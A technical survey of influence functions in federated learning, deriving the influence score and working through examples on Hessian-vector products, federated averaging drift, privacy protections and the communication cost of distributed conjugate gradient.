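# Computing Training-Data Influence in Federated Learning: Data Access, Communication Cost and Privacy

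## Influence functions and federated learning

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example had counted slightly more or less. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s to find the data points that dominate a regression. Machine-learning researchers now use it to trace a prediction back to the training examples that influenced it, and to find mislabelled data. Federated learning trains one model on data that stay with many separate holders, such as phones or hospitals. Each holder, or client, trains the model on its own records and sends only its changes to the model to a central server, which combines them with those from other clients.

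Influence functions are hard to compute in federated learning because they require derivatives over the whole training set, which no single party has.

### Deriving the influence score

Let z₁, …, zₙ be the training records, θ the model's parameters and L(z, θ) the loss on an example z. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss

R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ).

Leave-one-out retraining measures a record's contribution directly by deleting the record, training again, and comparing the two models' losses on a chosen test example, called the query. Doing this for each of a million records takes a million training runs. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought to modern machine learning a classical method that needs less computation. The method considers giving record z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ)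 + εL(z, θ), with the new minimum at θ̂(ε). Every record already has weight 1/n in R, so setting ε = −1/n deletes the record.

The gradient vanishes at a minimum, which gives, for every small ε,

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

Now differentiate with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The first term becomes H · dθ̂/dε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ̂. The second becomes ∇L(z, θ̂). Solving for the parameter change gives

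dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂),

and the chain rule turns this into a change in the query's loss:

influence score = −∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(record).

A negative score means that extra weight on the record would lower the query's loss, so the record helps. Multiplying the score by −1/n gives the estimated change in the query's loss if the record were deleted. Some papers omit the minus sign from the score's definition, which reverses the interpretation of its sign. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other records constrain the parameters. Where the loss surface is flat, that constraint is weak, and a single record can move the parameters a long way.

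The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, that the loss is twice differentiable, and that H is invertible. A strictly convex loss guarantees that H is invertible. Neural networks usually violate these assumptions. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points to loss surfaces that are flat or curve downwards in some directions, and to training runs that stop before they converge. The usual fix is damping, which replaces H with H + λI, where λ is a positive constant large enough to make the matrix invertible.

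Damping also changes what the score estimates. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, note that it amounts to adding a penalty on squared distance from the trained parameters. For neural networks, the score is therefore closer to an estimate of how the model would respond to reweighting a record while being held near its current state, a quantity called the proximal Bregman response function. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, accordingly interpret their scores as a response to upweighting, not as a prediction of retraining.

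### A worked example

In a small example, a model with one parameter θ predicts y as θx, with loss ½(θx − y)². The training set has three records (x, y): A = (1, 0), B = (1, 1) and C = (2, 5.5). The best parameter is θ = Σxy / Σx² = 12/6 = 2. Each record's second derivative is x², and their average is H = (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. For the query (1, 3), the model predicts 2, which gives a loss of 0.5 and a gradient of −1.

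| Record | Gradient | Influence score | Estimated change in query loss if deleted | Exact change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.0 | −0.333 | −0.320 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | −0.167 | −0.180 |
| C | −3 | −1.5 | +0.500 | +2.625 |

The estimate is good for A and B. For C it has the right sign but is too small by a factor of five, mainly because C supplies four of the six units of curvature (Σx²). Retraining without C leaves only two units, so the parameter moves by −3/2. The influence formula keeps C's curvature in the calculation and gives a move of only −3/6. The estimates still rank the three records correctly, which is what most applications need.

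Ignoring the deleted data's contribution to the curvature usually causes little error when deleting one record from a training set of many thousands. The error becomes noticeable when deleting a whole client that holds a large share of the data. Koh and Liang described nearly the same case, the effect of one hospital's patients on a model, as an open problem.

### Hessian-vector products

A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries. At ten million parameters, which is small by current standards, the matrix would fill about 400 terabytes. Forming and inverting it takes on the order of np² + p³ operations.

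The score does not require the matrix itself, though. Write g for the query gradient. It is enough to find the vector s that solves Hs = g, since the score for any record is then −sᵀ∇L(record). One solution s serves every record in the training set. And solvers for Hs = g only ever need to multiply H by a vector. That product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v:

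Hv = d/dr ∇R(θ̂ + rv), evaluated at r = 0.

Automatic differentiation computes this exactly, at about the cost of an ordinary gradient, and never stores more than a few vectors of length p.

Koh and Liang used two solvers. Conjugate gradient treats the equation as a minimisation problem, that of ½sᵀHs − gᵀs. It needs up to p steps for an exact answer but usually gets close in far fewer. Each step, however, passes over all n records. The second solver, LiSSA, estimates H from a random sample of records at each step. Its core is the repeated correction

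s ← s − α(Hs − g),

where α is a step size. In the worked example, with H = 2, g = −1 and α = 0.25, the values starting from zero run −0.25, −0.375, −0.4375, and approach the true answer of −0.5. With many parameters the steepest direction of the loss surface limits the step size, so the flat directions converge slowly. Koh and Liang took 5,000 steps and averaged ten repeats for a simple classifier of handwritten digits.

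Stopping early saves steps but can make the score less accurate. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that stopping after J steps acts like extra damping of about 1/(αJ), which affects the flat directions most. In their tests on two image datasets, a good deal of the score's accuracy came from those directions.

R is an average over records, so the Hessian-vector product Hv is too. In federated learning, each client can therefore compute its own part of the sum.

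### How accurate the scores are on central data

Influence functions make large errors for neural networks even when one party holds all the data, and any federated method inherits those errors. In Koh and Liang's early experiments, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely for a logistic regression model, and their correlation was 0.86 for a convolutional network that had not converged. But that network had only 2,616 parameters, and the retraining started from the already trained model, which keeps the new model close to the old one.

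More recent work mostly uses a harder test, the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data, add up the influence scores of the records in each subset, and compute the rank correlation between those sums and the retrained models' actual outcomes. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi et al., 2026) reports this score for GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, using 400 retrained models and 50 queries. EK-FAC, the standard large-scale approximation of the Hessian, scored 0.26, and TrackStar, which compresses gradients to save storage, scored 0.18. SOURCE, which splits the training run into a few segments and approximates the effect of each, scored 0.39, and MAGIC, which differentiates through every step of training, scored 0.98.

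So the data do determine the outcome predictably, and most of the loss of accuracy comes from the shortcuts. However, the scores depend on the test. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replayed one particular training run with single sequences removed. In this test, MAGIC scored 0.833 on GPT-2, slightly below a rival method that models the optimiser's internal state (0.845). Scores from the two tests should not be compared directly.

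EK-FAC, which recurs throughout this literature, replaces the Hessian with a simpler matrix that has no negative curvature and ignores interactions between layers. It builds each layer's block from two small matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. It then corrects the scale along each direction, a step that K-FAC omits. The same approximation can be reused for every query, but extra computation does not remove its built-in errors.

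*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) tested whether those errors matter, using small networks trained on 1,617 images of digits and about 5,000 retrainings per setting. Closer approximations to the Hessian consistently gave better scores, with EK-FAC ahead of K-FAC and behind the less simplified matrices. Wang and colleagues also found that closer approximations gave better scores. Their method, ASTRA, starts from EK-FAC's answer and refines it with a few hundred solver steps, where a plain solver may need thousands. It reached correlations of around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 after averaging over several trained models. On a convolutional network, the averaged version reached 0.6, against 0.25 for EK-FAC.

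*A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (2026) notes that exact solutions are practical only for fairly small models and can take more computation than retraining, while approximations make the influence scores less reliable.

Bayesian influence functions avoid the Hessian. Kreer and colleagues take many small random steps around the trained parameters and track the losses on the record and on the query. The score is the negative covariance of the two losses. The method matched EK-FAC on a standard image dataset but did worse on a small language model, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling. It was about five times slower than EK-FAC on the image model, but about a hundred times faster on the largest language models they timed.

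Influence scores that correlate highly with retraining can still miss the examples a person would call responsible. Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of language models, one with and one without the sentences that contain a certain grammatical pattern or fact, and checked whether influence scores could find those sentences. Up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences were correct for one grammatical pattern, but at most 35% were correct for facts. Many of the wrong sentences were loosely related to the fact, such as sentences that mention Paris but not France. I would not treat the top-ranked records as causes, even without the added difficulty of federated learning.

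### Federated averaging

*Towards Understanding the Influence of Individual Clients in Federated Learning* (Xue, Niu and colleagues, 2020) describes federated averaging as the first and most widely used algorithm for federated training. Round t goes as follows.

1. The server picks some clients and sends them the current parameters θₜ₋₁.
2. Each chosen client k starts from θₜ₋₁ and takes m gradient steps on the average loss Lₖ over its own records: θ ← θ − η∇Lₖ(θ), where η is the learning rate. Call the result θₜ⁽ᵏ⁾.
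3. The server averages the results, giving each client a weight proportional to its number of records nₖ:

θₜ = Σₖ (nₖ/N) θₜ⁽ᵏ⁾,

where N is the number of records that the round's clients hold between them. A client can equally well return its update, θₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ − θₜ₋₁, since the server can add the averaged updates to the old parameters.

If every client takes part and takes one local step, a round is the same as one gradient step on the pooled data. More local steps reduce communication but can change where training ends up. Suppose three clients each hold one record from the worked example (A, B and C). If each trains until it fits its own record, they return 0, 1 and 2.75, which average 1.25, while the pooled loss is lowest at 2. More rounds change nothing, because each client returns the same value again. The example is extreme, but some gap is common when clients' data differ in distribution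 (non-IID data). Training can therefore settle at a point where the influence formula's first assumption fails, even for a convex loss.

The type of client also matters. Phones may number in the millions, have little computing power and connect intermittently. A server cannot count on reaching a given phone again after training, so methods that need repeated replies from the same clients are hard to use. Hospitals or firms are fewer, have more computing power and stay reachable, so an iterative solver may be possible. However, they tend to have legal duties of confidentiality, and each may hold so much data that removing it is a large change to the training set.

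### Protecting what clients send

Keeping records on the client does not by itself keep them private, because gradients and updates can reveal the data behind them. Most work in this area assumes an honest-but-curious server, whose operator follows the protocol but tries to learn what they can from the messages that arrive. *A Practical Influence Approximation for Privacy-Preserving Data Filtering in Federated Learning* (Rokvic, Danassis and Faltings, 2022) makes this assumption about the clients as well, which matters whenever one client evaluates another's data.

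Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see the sum of the clients' messages but no individual message. A common construction adds random masks that cancel in the sum. Suppose two clients want to send 5 and 3, and secretly agree on the random number 17. The first sends 5 + 17 = 22 and the second sends 3 − 17 = −14. The server adds these and gets 8, the correct total. Real protocols do this for every parameter and many pairs of clients, use arithmetic in which a masked message looks entirely random, and include a way to recover when a client drops out. Federated averaging needs only the sum, but the sum is a poor basis for estimating what one client contributed, which the protocol is designed to hide.

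Secure aggregation puts no limit on what the sum itself reveals. Differential privacy does. In the definition that Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*, use, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible outputs,

Pr(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ.

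Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. For example, in a survey where people give their true yes-or-no answer with probability ¾ and the opposite answer with probability ¼, changing one person's true answer changes the probability of either reply by a factor of three, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ = 0. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee provides very little protection in the worst case.

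In differential privacy, a trusted server can add noise after combining the clients' messages. In local differential privacy, each client adds noise before sending anything, which also protects its data from the server but usually reduces accuracy more. Both approaches are in tension with influence scores, because differential privacy limits the effect of a single record, which is what an influence score measures.

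### Where the ingredients are

Rokvic and colleagues call the influence formula "ill-matched" to federated learning, citing the computation and communication it requires and its lack of privacy. The worked example shows why a client cannot rely on its own data alone. If the holders of A, B and C each divide by their own curvature (1, 1 and 4) instead of the shared value of 2, their scores are 2, 1 and −0.75, which makes C look like the least influential record when it is the most influential by a wide margin.

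| Ingredient | Central training | Federated training | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query gradient, ∇L(query) | The developer | The server, if it has test examples; otherwise the client with the query | It must reach the other parties, and a client's query may be private |
| Hessian, H | The developer, who can compute products with it from all the records | Nobody; each client can compute only its own part | Each solver step over the full data needs replies from many clients |
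| Record gradient, ∇L(record) | The developer | Only the client that holds the record | Sending it can expose the record, and secure aggregation hides it in a sum |

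## Choosing what to measure when the server cannot see the records

An influence score in federated learning can measure the effect of a single record, a client's entire dataset, or a client's contribution to one round of training. This choice determines who can compute the score and how well the influence formula fits.

### Records, clients and rounds

The server has no list of records to test, so Xue and colleagues gave up record-level scores. They defined a client's influence as the change in the model when that client is removed from every round and the other participants of each round stay the same. Clients can still compute record-level scores if they cooperate. Each client can list its own records and compute their gradients, so it can score them if another party supplies the rest of the formula, the solution s of Hs = g for the query.

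For a client's part in one round, the server needs only the updates it has just received. Leaving client c out of the average changes the round's result by

(n_c / (N − n_c)) · (θₜ − θₜ⁽ᶜ⁾),

where n_c is the client's number of records and N the total for the round. The server can then compare the two models' losses on test examples. *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning* (2020) uses a more elaborate version based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. It averages a client's effect over all subsets of that round's participants and adds the results over rounds. With five participants, the server evaluates 31 averaged models per round and retrains nothing. Both versions require individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

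| Unit | Who can compute the score | Who sees it | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | The client that holds it, given s | That client, and the server if the client reports it | Finding mislabelled records; estimating the effect of deleting one person's data |
| Client | The server, from updates or with clients' help | The server | Payment; excluding a harmful client; estimating the effect of a withdrawal |
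| Client in one round | The server, from that round's updates and test examples | The server | Catching a bad update during training; running totals for payment |

Client scores can help with debugging, though the measured gains are modest. When Xue and colleagues dropped the 30% of clients with the worst scores partway through training a logistic regression model, accuracy rose from 53.86% to 55.66%. On a convolutional network, dropping the worst 5% raised accuracy from 76.10% to 76.50%.

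*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) has the server select data by the value of each block of a client's data and pay the client according to the sum of those values. Influence scores also add up across a client's records. The true effect of removing a client, however, is not the sum of the effects of removing each record, because the records jointly constrain the model.

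### Removing many records at once

In the previous section's worked example, suppose one client holds both A and B. Retraining without that client moves the parameter from 2 to 2.75, a change of 0.75. The influence formula predicts a change of only 0.5 because, as with C, it still includes the deleted records' curvature. A Newton step divides by the curvature of the remaining records and gives 0.75, which is exact for a quadratic loss.

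Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, measured this kind of error for logistic regression. On each of five datasets they built 1,700 groups, many of them made of similar records, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the data. The predicted effects ranked the groups in nearly the same order as the actual effects, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but their magnitudes were often far off and usually too small. The researchers also constructed cases in which the two rankings no longer agree, so the high correlations may not hold on other datasets.

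In one of their case studies, which resembles a federation, crowdworkers had each written part of a language dataset. A worker's influence showed no correlation with the number of examples they had contributed. If the same is true of federated clients, paying them per record would not reward them for their influence on the model.

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) offers a partial correction that takes little computation. It computes a separate Newton step for each record and adds up the results. For logistic regression, this only requires multiplying each record's influence by an easily computed factor. Across five datasets, with 0.1% to 5% of the records removed, the corrected estimates closely matched retraining where the ordinary ones underestimated the change. However, the guarantee requires that different records constrain the model in mostly different directions,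 so it does not cover a client whose records resemble one another. For the client with A and B, the corrected estimate is 0.6, still below 0.75.

How fast the error grows matters when clients differ in size. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) analyses logistic regression on Gaussian data. Once the number of removed records is well above the number of parameters, removing ten times as many random records widens the gap between the influence estimate and the Newton step by a factor of about 32. For the worst choice of records, the factor is about 100. A client's records are not a random sample, so its error probably lies between the random and worst cases. The proof also assumes that the number removed is far below the square root of the dataset's size, which is 1,000 for a million records, and a hospital in a small consortium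 would easily exceed that limit.

The evidence is worse for neural networks. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a term to the influence estimate for how far a group's average curvature differs from that of the whole dataset. With logistic regression on handwritten digits, the term improved the estimate's correlation with retraining by at least 15% for groups drawn from a single class, and usually by more than 40% for random groups larger than 36% of the data. On a small network with two hidden layers, the estimates did not correlate significantly with retraining, with or without the term. Client-level influence scores are therefore reasonable for ranking clients of a convex model, but they should be checked against actual removals if they are used to set payments or if the model is a deep network.

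A Newton step for a whole client suits federated learning fairly well, since the server can leave that client out when it adds up the Hessian-vector products. But this requires a separate solve for each client, whereas the ordinary formula uses one solve for all of them.

### Where federated averaging ends

Even a perfect correction for group size would rely on the assumption that training ended at the minimum of the pooled loss. Training can end elsewhere when clients take several local steps per round, as in the earlier example with three clients.

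Take two clients of equal size. Client 1 has loss ½θ², with curvature 1 and its minimum at 0. Client 2 has loss ½ · 4(θ − 10)², with curvature 4 and its minimum at 10. The pooled loss is lowest at the average of the two minima weighted by curvature:

(1 · 0 + 4 · 10) / (1 + 4) = 8.

Now run federated averaging with learning rate η. One gradient step multiplies a client's distance from its own minimum by 1 − ηh, where h is its curvature. After m steps the client has covered the fraction

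s = 1 − (1 − ηh)ᵐ

of that distance. Averaging stops moving the model when the two clients' pulls cancel, at

θ = (s₁ · 0 + s₂ · 10) / (s₁ + s₂).

This is the pooled formula with s in place of h. With one local step, s = ηh and the two answers agree. With more steps, both fractions approach 1, so client 2 loses the extra weight that its higher curvature should give it. The table uses η = 0.1. It compares the actual effect of removing client 1, which always moves the model to 10, with the influence formula evaluated at the point where averaging ended.

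| Local steps per round | Averaging ends at | Actual move if client 1 leaves | Influence estimate of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 7.71 | 2.29 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 6.93 | 3.07 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 6.04 | 3.96 | 1.21 |
| Very many | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |

The estimate falls as the true effect rises. With one local step, the estimate is too low because of the group effect described above, and a Newton step corrects this. With ten local steps, the Newton step still underestimates the move, giving 1.51 when the true value is 3.96, because it also relies on the clients' gradients cancelling at the end of training.

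Pathak and Wainwright (2020) proved in *FedSplit* that if federated averaging with several local steps converges, it does so at a point where the gradients from all the clients' local steps sum to zero. This point is generally not a minimum of the pooled loss. The exception is when all clients share a minimum, but Pathak and Wainwright point out that the clients would then have little reason to train together.

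Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, calculates how large the gap can get for quadratic losses. Let μ and L be the lowest and highest curvatures, and χ the ratio of s at curvature L to s at curvature μ. The greatest possible distance between the end of averaging and the pooled minimum is

ζ · (L − μχ) / (2μL√χ),

where ζ is the root-mean-square size of the clients' gradients at the pooled minimum, a measure of how strongly they disagree. In the ten-step example ζ = 8 and χ ≈ 1.53, which gives a limit of 2.00. The actual gap is 1.96, so two ordinary-looking clients come close to the worst case.

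Neural networks have no such formula. But *An Operator Splitting View of Federated Learning* (2021) tested federated averaging on least squares, logistic regression and a convolutional network, and the end point appeared to depend on the learning rate and the number of local steps. Lowering the learning rate during training shrinks the gap, but *Local Adaptivity in Federated Learning* (2021) shows that a gap remains when clients use different learning rates or numbers of steps. Unequal steps are common because a client that makes one pass over its data takes more steps if it has more records. *Local Epochs as Optimal Stopping* (2026) notes that plain averaging then gives extra weight to clients that train longer.

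One remedy is to change the training. Pathak and Wainwright designed FedSplit to end at the pooled minimum, and *SCAFFOLD* (2019) corrects each client's local steps for client drift, the pull towards the client's own minimum. Another remedy is to change the formula. *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning* (Charles and Konečný, 2021) shows that, for quadratic losses, local training amounts to minimising a surrogate loss. In the example, the surrogate's curvatures are the values of s, and a Newton step that uses them recovers the true move of 3.96, but this works only where the surrogate is known.

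### Random participation

The two clients above took part in every round, but in large federations the server picks only a few clients each round. *FedVARP* (2022) lists this partial participation as a source of error separate from client drift and gradient noise.

Suppose the server picks one of the two clients at random each round, with ten local steps as before. The final model is above 9.9 if the server picks client 2 last and below 3.5 if it picks client 1 last. The average over many runs is again 6.04, but no single run ends near that value. Removing client 1 therefore changes the model by less than 0.1 in half the runs and by more than 6.5 in the other half. The model without client 1 is the same in every run here because only client 2 remains, but with more clients it would also vary from run to run.

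An influence score can describe a single training run or the distribution of possible runs. *MAGIC* (2025) holds the randomness of one run fixed and estimates how the resulting model would have differed without some of its training data. For a language model with two billion parameters, *MAGIC*'s predictions of test loss after the removal of random 1% subsets had a correlation of 0.97 with the real losses. In a federation, the same approach means fixing which clients took part in each round. Xue and colleagues' definition does this and leaves the removed client's place empty, whereas a real server would probably fill it.

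*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) compares the distributions of training outcomes with and without a record. It measures the difference by the change in mean, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution has to shift to become the other. These measures can rank records differently. In a small regression task, removing one record moved the average prediction most, but removing another changed the distribution most, mainly by making the predictions much less certain.

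For debugging a model already in use, influence should be measured on the single training run that produced it, since that model has the fault. A single run is a worse basis for paying clients. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning*, point out that round-by-round Shapley values give no credit in a round to clients the server did not pick, so two clients with identical data can earn different amounts. If the server picks 5 of 100 clients at random each round, a client has a 36% chance of sitting out the first 20 rounds and earning nothing. Because clients' contributions change slowly between rounds, the missing values can be estimated from the observed ones. This brings the score closer to an average over possible selections, but it means paying clients for contributions nobody observed.

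### Who holds the query

An influence score also depends on whose test examples define the loss. In the two-client example, removing client 1 reduces the loss on client 2's data as much as any change could, but increases the loss on client 1's data.

A public validation set is the simplest choice. Every party can compute the query gradient itself, so no one has to share private test data. However, the public examples may differ from the clients' data, and a client that knows the validation set can tailor its updates to it.

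A server with its own test set can score clients without sending anything out, by evaluating models it already has. Xue et al. and Fan et al. both do this. Scoring individual records is harder because the server must send clients the query gradient or the vector s, and both carry information about the test examples. The clients then report their own scores, so they have a reason to exaggerate if pay rises with the score, as in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning*.

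Sometimes only clients have suitable test data, or the query is a prediction about one hospital's patient. Rokvic and colleagues let clients test one another's data. A contributor trains briefly on a batch of its data, adds noise, and sends the last layer of its model to all the other clients. Each client checks whether the new layer lowers the loss on its own private test data and sends the server a single vote, randomised for privacy. The server combines the votes to decide whether to accept the batch.

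The testers reveal very little in this scheme, but the contributor reveals more than in ordinary federated averaging because every other client receives its noisy layer. A vote shows only whether a contribution helps or hurts, which is enough for filtering but not for setting a payment. Because the votes are combined, a client with unusual data could be voted down even when its records help the few clients with similar data.

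### Training without a server

Some systems have no server. Each participant, or node, trains its own model on its own data, then averages it with the models of its neighbours in a network. There is therefore no single final model on which to measure a record's influence. A record first changes its holder's model, then the neighbours' models, and later those of more distant nodes.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DICE*, define influence for this setting. Suppose node j trains on a batch of records in one round. The batch's one-hop influence is the resulting change in test loss across j and its neighbours:

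qⱼ [L(θⱼ after the update) − L(θⱼ before)] + Σₖ qₖ [L(θₖ with the update) − L(θₖ without it)].

The sum runs over the neighbours k, and the q's are the nodes' weights. "Without" means that k averages in j's old model instead of its new one. A negative value means the batch helped. The multi-hop version adds the changes at nodes two or more steps away, measuring each change in the round when the update first reaches that node.

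Computing this exactly would require a second copy of every affected model. The estimator replaces each change in loss with a gradient multiplied by the change in parameters. If Δⱼ is j's update and Wₖⱼ the weight that k gives to j's model when averaging, the one-hop estimate is

[qⱼ ∇L(θⱼ) + Σₖ qₖ Wₖⱼ ∇L(θₖ)]ᵀ Δⱼ.

The one-hop case involves no Hessian. Over longer paths, each intermediate node trains before passing the update on, which multiplies the update's effect by I − ηH, where H is the Hessian on that node's own batch. The effect is also multiplied by the averaging weight at each hop. On a ring where every node gives a weight of ⅓ to itself and to each of its two neighbours, an update reaches the next node at a third of its strength and the one after that at a ninth, ignoring curvature.

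Each neighbour can compute its own term of the sum because it receives j's parameters and can work out j's gradient from them. Sharing parameters this way reduces privacy, since neighbours see individual models that secure aggregation would have hidden from a server.

Zhu and colleagues tested the one-hop estimate on a ring of 32 nodes, each with 512 images. In plots of 30 comparisons each, the estimates closely followed the measured changes in loss for two types of network and three image datasets. They measured the effect of one batch in one round, so the test shows that the gradient approximation is good over a single step, but not how the final models would differ if a node had never taken part.

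In a second experiment, each node had five neighbours, one of which trained on randomly relabelled images. The faulty neighbour's score usually stood out. Detecting faulty neighbours may be the most practical use of the method, because a node can run the check alone and stop averaging with a neighbour that harms its model.

The scores are less suitable for payment. When the researchers placed the same batch of images at different nodes of a 16-node network, it had much more influence at nodes whose models the other nodes weighted heavily. Two nodes with identical data can therefore earn different amounts because of their positions in the network.

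## Computing with a Hessian that is spread across clients

Clients can compute exact influence scores together without moving any records. The training loss is an average over records, so its Hessian is the average of the clients' own Hessians, weighted by how many records each client holds:

H = Σₖ (nₖ/N) Hₖ,

where Hₖ is the Hessian of client k's average loss, nₖ its number of records and N the total. For any vector v, it follows that

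Hv = Σₖ (nₖ/N) Hₖv.

Each client can compute its own product Hₖv, which is all a solver for Hs = g needs from the clients. The obstacle is the number of exchanges, because every step of the solver requires a new one.

### Distributed conjugate gradient

Suppose training has finished, every client has the final parameters, and the server has the query gradient g. Conjugate gradient then runs as follows.

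1. The server starts with the guess s = 0, the residual r = g (the gap between g and Hs) and the search direction v = r.
2. The server sends v to every client, and each client k returns Hₖv.
3. The server forms the weighted sum q = Hv. If it uses damping, it adds λv itself.
4. The server computes the step length a = rᵀr / vᵀq, then changes the guess to s + av and the residual to r − aq.
5. The new search direction is the new residual plus b times the old direction, where b is the squared length of the new residual divided by that of the old one. The server goes back to step 2 unless the residual is small enough.

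As an example, suppose two clients have equal numbers of records, the model has two parameters, and the query gradient is g = (4, 0). Client 1's Hessian has rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), and client 2's has rows (3, 4) and (4, 10). The pooled Hessian, which nobody forms, has rows (2, 2) and (2, 6).

| Round | Server sends v | Client 1 returns | Client 2 returns | Average | New guess s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
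| 1 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (12, 16) | (8, 8) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (4, −4) | (4, −8) | (−4, −24) | (0, −16) | (3, −1) |

The second guess is exact, because conjugate gradient needs at most as many steps as the model has parameters. If each client instead solved the equation with its own Hessian and the server averaged the solutions, the result would be about (3.4, −0.6). The general reason, which Sen, Nair and Mohan (2025) give in *Accelerated Training of Federated Learning via Second-Order Methods*, is that averaging the inverses of the clients' Hessians does not give the inverse of their average Hessian.

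The server then sends s to the clients, which score their own records. A record with gradient (1, 2) gets a score of −(3·1 − 1·2) = −1, so it helps with this query. The client does not have to store any gradients, because sᵀ∇L(record) is the rate at which the record's loss changes along s, and automatic differentiation can compute that rate in one forward pass.

A neural network's loss can curve downwards along some directions, so vᵀq may be zero or negative and conjugate gradient can break down. Clients can instead return products with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that has no negative curvature. This matrix is also an average over records, so the protocol stays the same.

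The protocol follows from the algebra, and its two parts appear in separate published systems. *Communication-Efficient Distributed Optimization of Self-Concordant Empirical Loss* (Zhang and Xiao, 2015) describes the same exchange of vectors between a master machine and its workers, but uses it to train a model. *Enabling SQL-based Training Data Debugging for Federated Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses conjugate gradient to compute influence scores. In its system, FedRain, two companies hold different features of the same people, such as income and bank deposits. When a user complains about a result, for example that the model rejects too many high-income applicants, the companies solve one equation for that complaint and then score every training record.

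FedRain needs only 10 to 20 conjugate gradient steps for its logistic regression models, but a deep network would probably need more. The companies exchange encrypted vectors with one entry per record, so the messages grow with the dataset, whereas they grow with the model when clients hold separate records.

### Solving for the query first

Because the Hessian is symmetric, two calculations give the same influence score. The server can solve for the query, s = H⁻¹∇L(query), and let clients multiply s by their record gradients. Or it can solve for each record, t = H⁻¹∇L(record), and multiply t by the query gradient. With a million records and 100 communication rounds per solve, the first calculation takes 100 rounds and the second takes 100 million. The second also requires clients to reveal individual record gradients to the server.

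The second ordering suits one removal and many queries. If a client leaves, the server can solve once with that client's total gradient on the right-hand side. The solution estimates how the parameters would change, and the server can then use it to evaluate any number of test examples.

Several queries can share the same rounds. If only the sum of their influence scores is needed, the server adds up the query gradients and solves one linear system. If each query needs its own scores, the server sends one vector per query in each round, so traffic grows in proportion to the number of queries but waiting time does not.

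When clients compute the Hessian-vector products in Koh and Liang's method, each message is one vector of the model's size, however many records the client holds. Rokvic and colleagues object that the method "requires transferring all of the (either training or test) data" in each round of federated learning, but this is true only if the server computes the products itself.

Their broader complaint about communication is stronger. For a model with a million parameters, 100 rounds transfer 800 MB per client. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, one of the datasets they used, take up about 150 MB uncompressed. Keeping the data in place can therefore use more bandwidth than collecting it. The products can also leak information about the records.

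*Lazy But Effective* (2025) also objects to the computation needed to form and invert the Hessian, but Hessian-vector products avoid this. Its other objection is that the loss must be strictly convex and twice differentiable, which applies equally to the distributed calculation.

### What one query costs

A vector with one million entries takes 4 MB at four bytes per entry. In each round, the server sends one such vector to each client and receives one back, for a total of 8 MB per client. The table gives the same calculation for two other cases. The first is a low-rank adapter, a set of small trainable matrices added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. It has rank 8 and is attached to two matrices in each of 32 layers of width 4,096, which gives 4.2 million parameters. The second is a full model with 7 billion parameters.

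| Model | One round, per client | 100 rounds | 265 rounds | One client's full Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million parameters | 8 MB | 800 MB | 2.1 GB | 4 TB |
| Adapter, 4.2 million | 34 MB | 3.4 GB | 8.9 GB | 70 TB |
| 7 billion parameters | 56 GB | 5.6 TB | 15 TB | 196 million TB |

Sending whole Hessians is infeasible at any of these sizes. *Communication-Efficient Federated Hypergradient Computation via Aggregated Iterative Differentiation* (2023) rules it out for the same reason. The vectors are small enough to send for the first two models. For the third, a hospital with a one-gigabit-per-second connection would spend seven and a half minutes per round on transfers alone, or 33 hours over 265 rounds. For the adapter, transfers would take about 70 seconds over the same number of rounds, but the scores would cover only the records' influence on the adapter.

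The server's traffic is one client's traffic multiplied by the number of clients. With 1,000 clients and a million parameters, it handles 8 GB per round. Each client also has to pass over all its records in every round, so 265 rounds take each client about as much computation as 265 full gradients.

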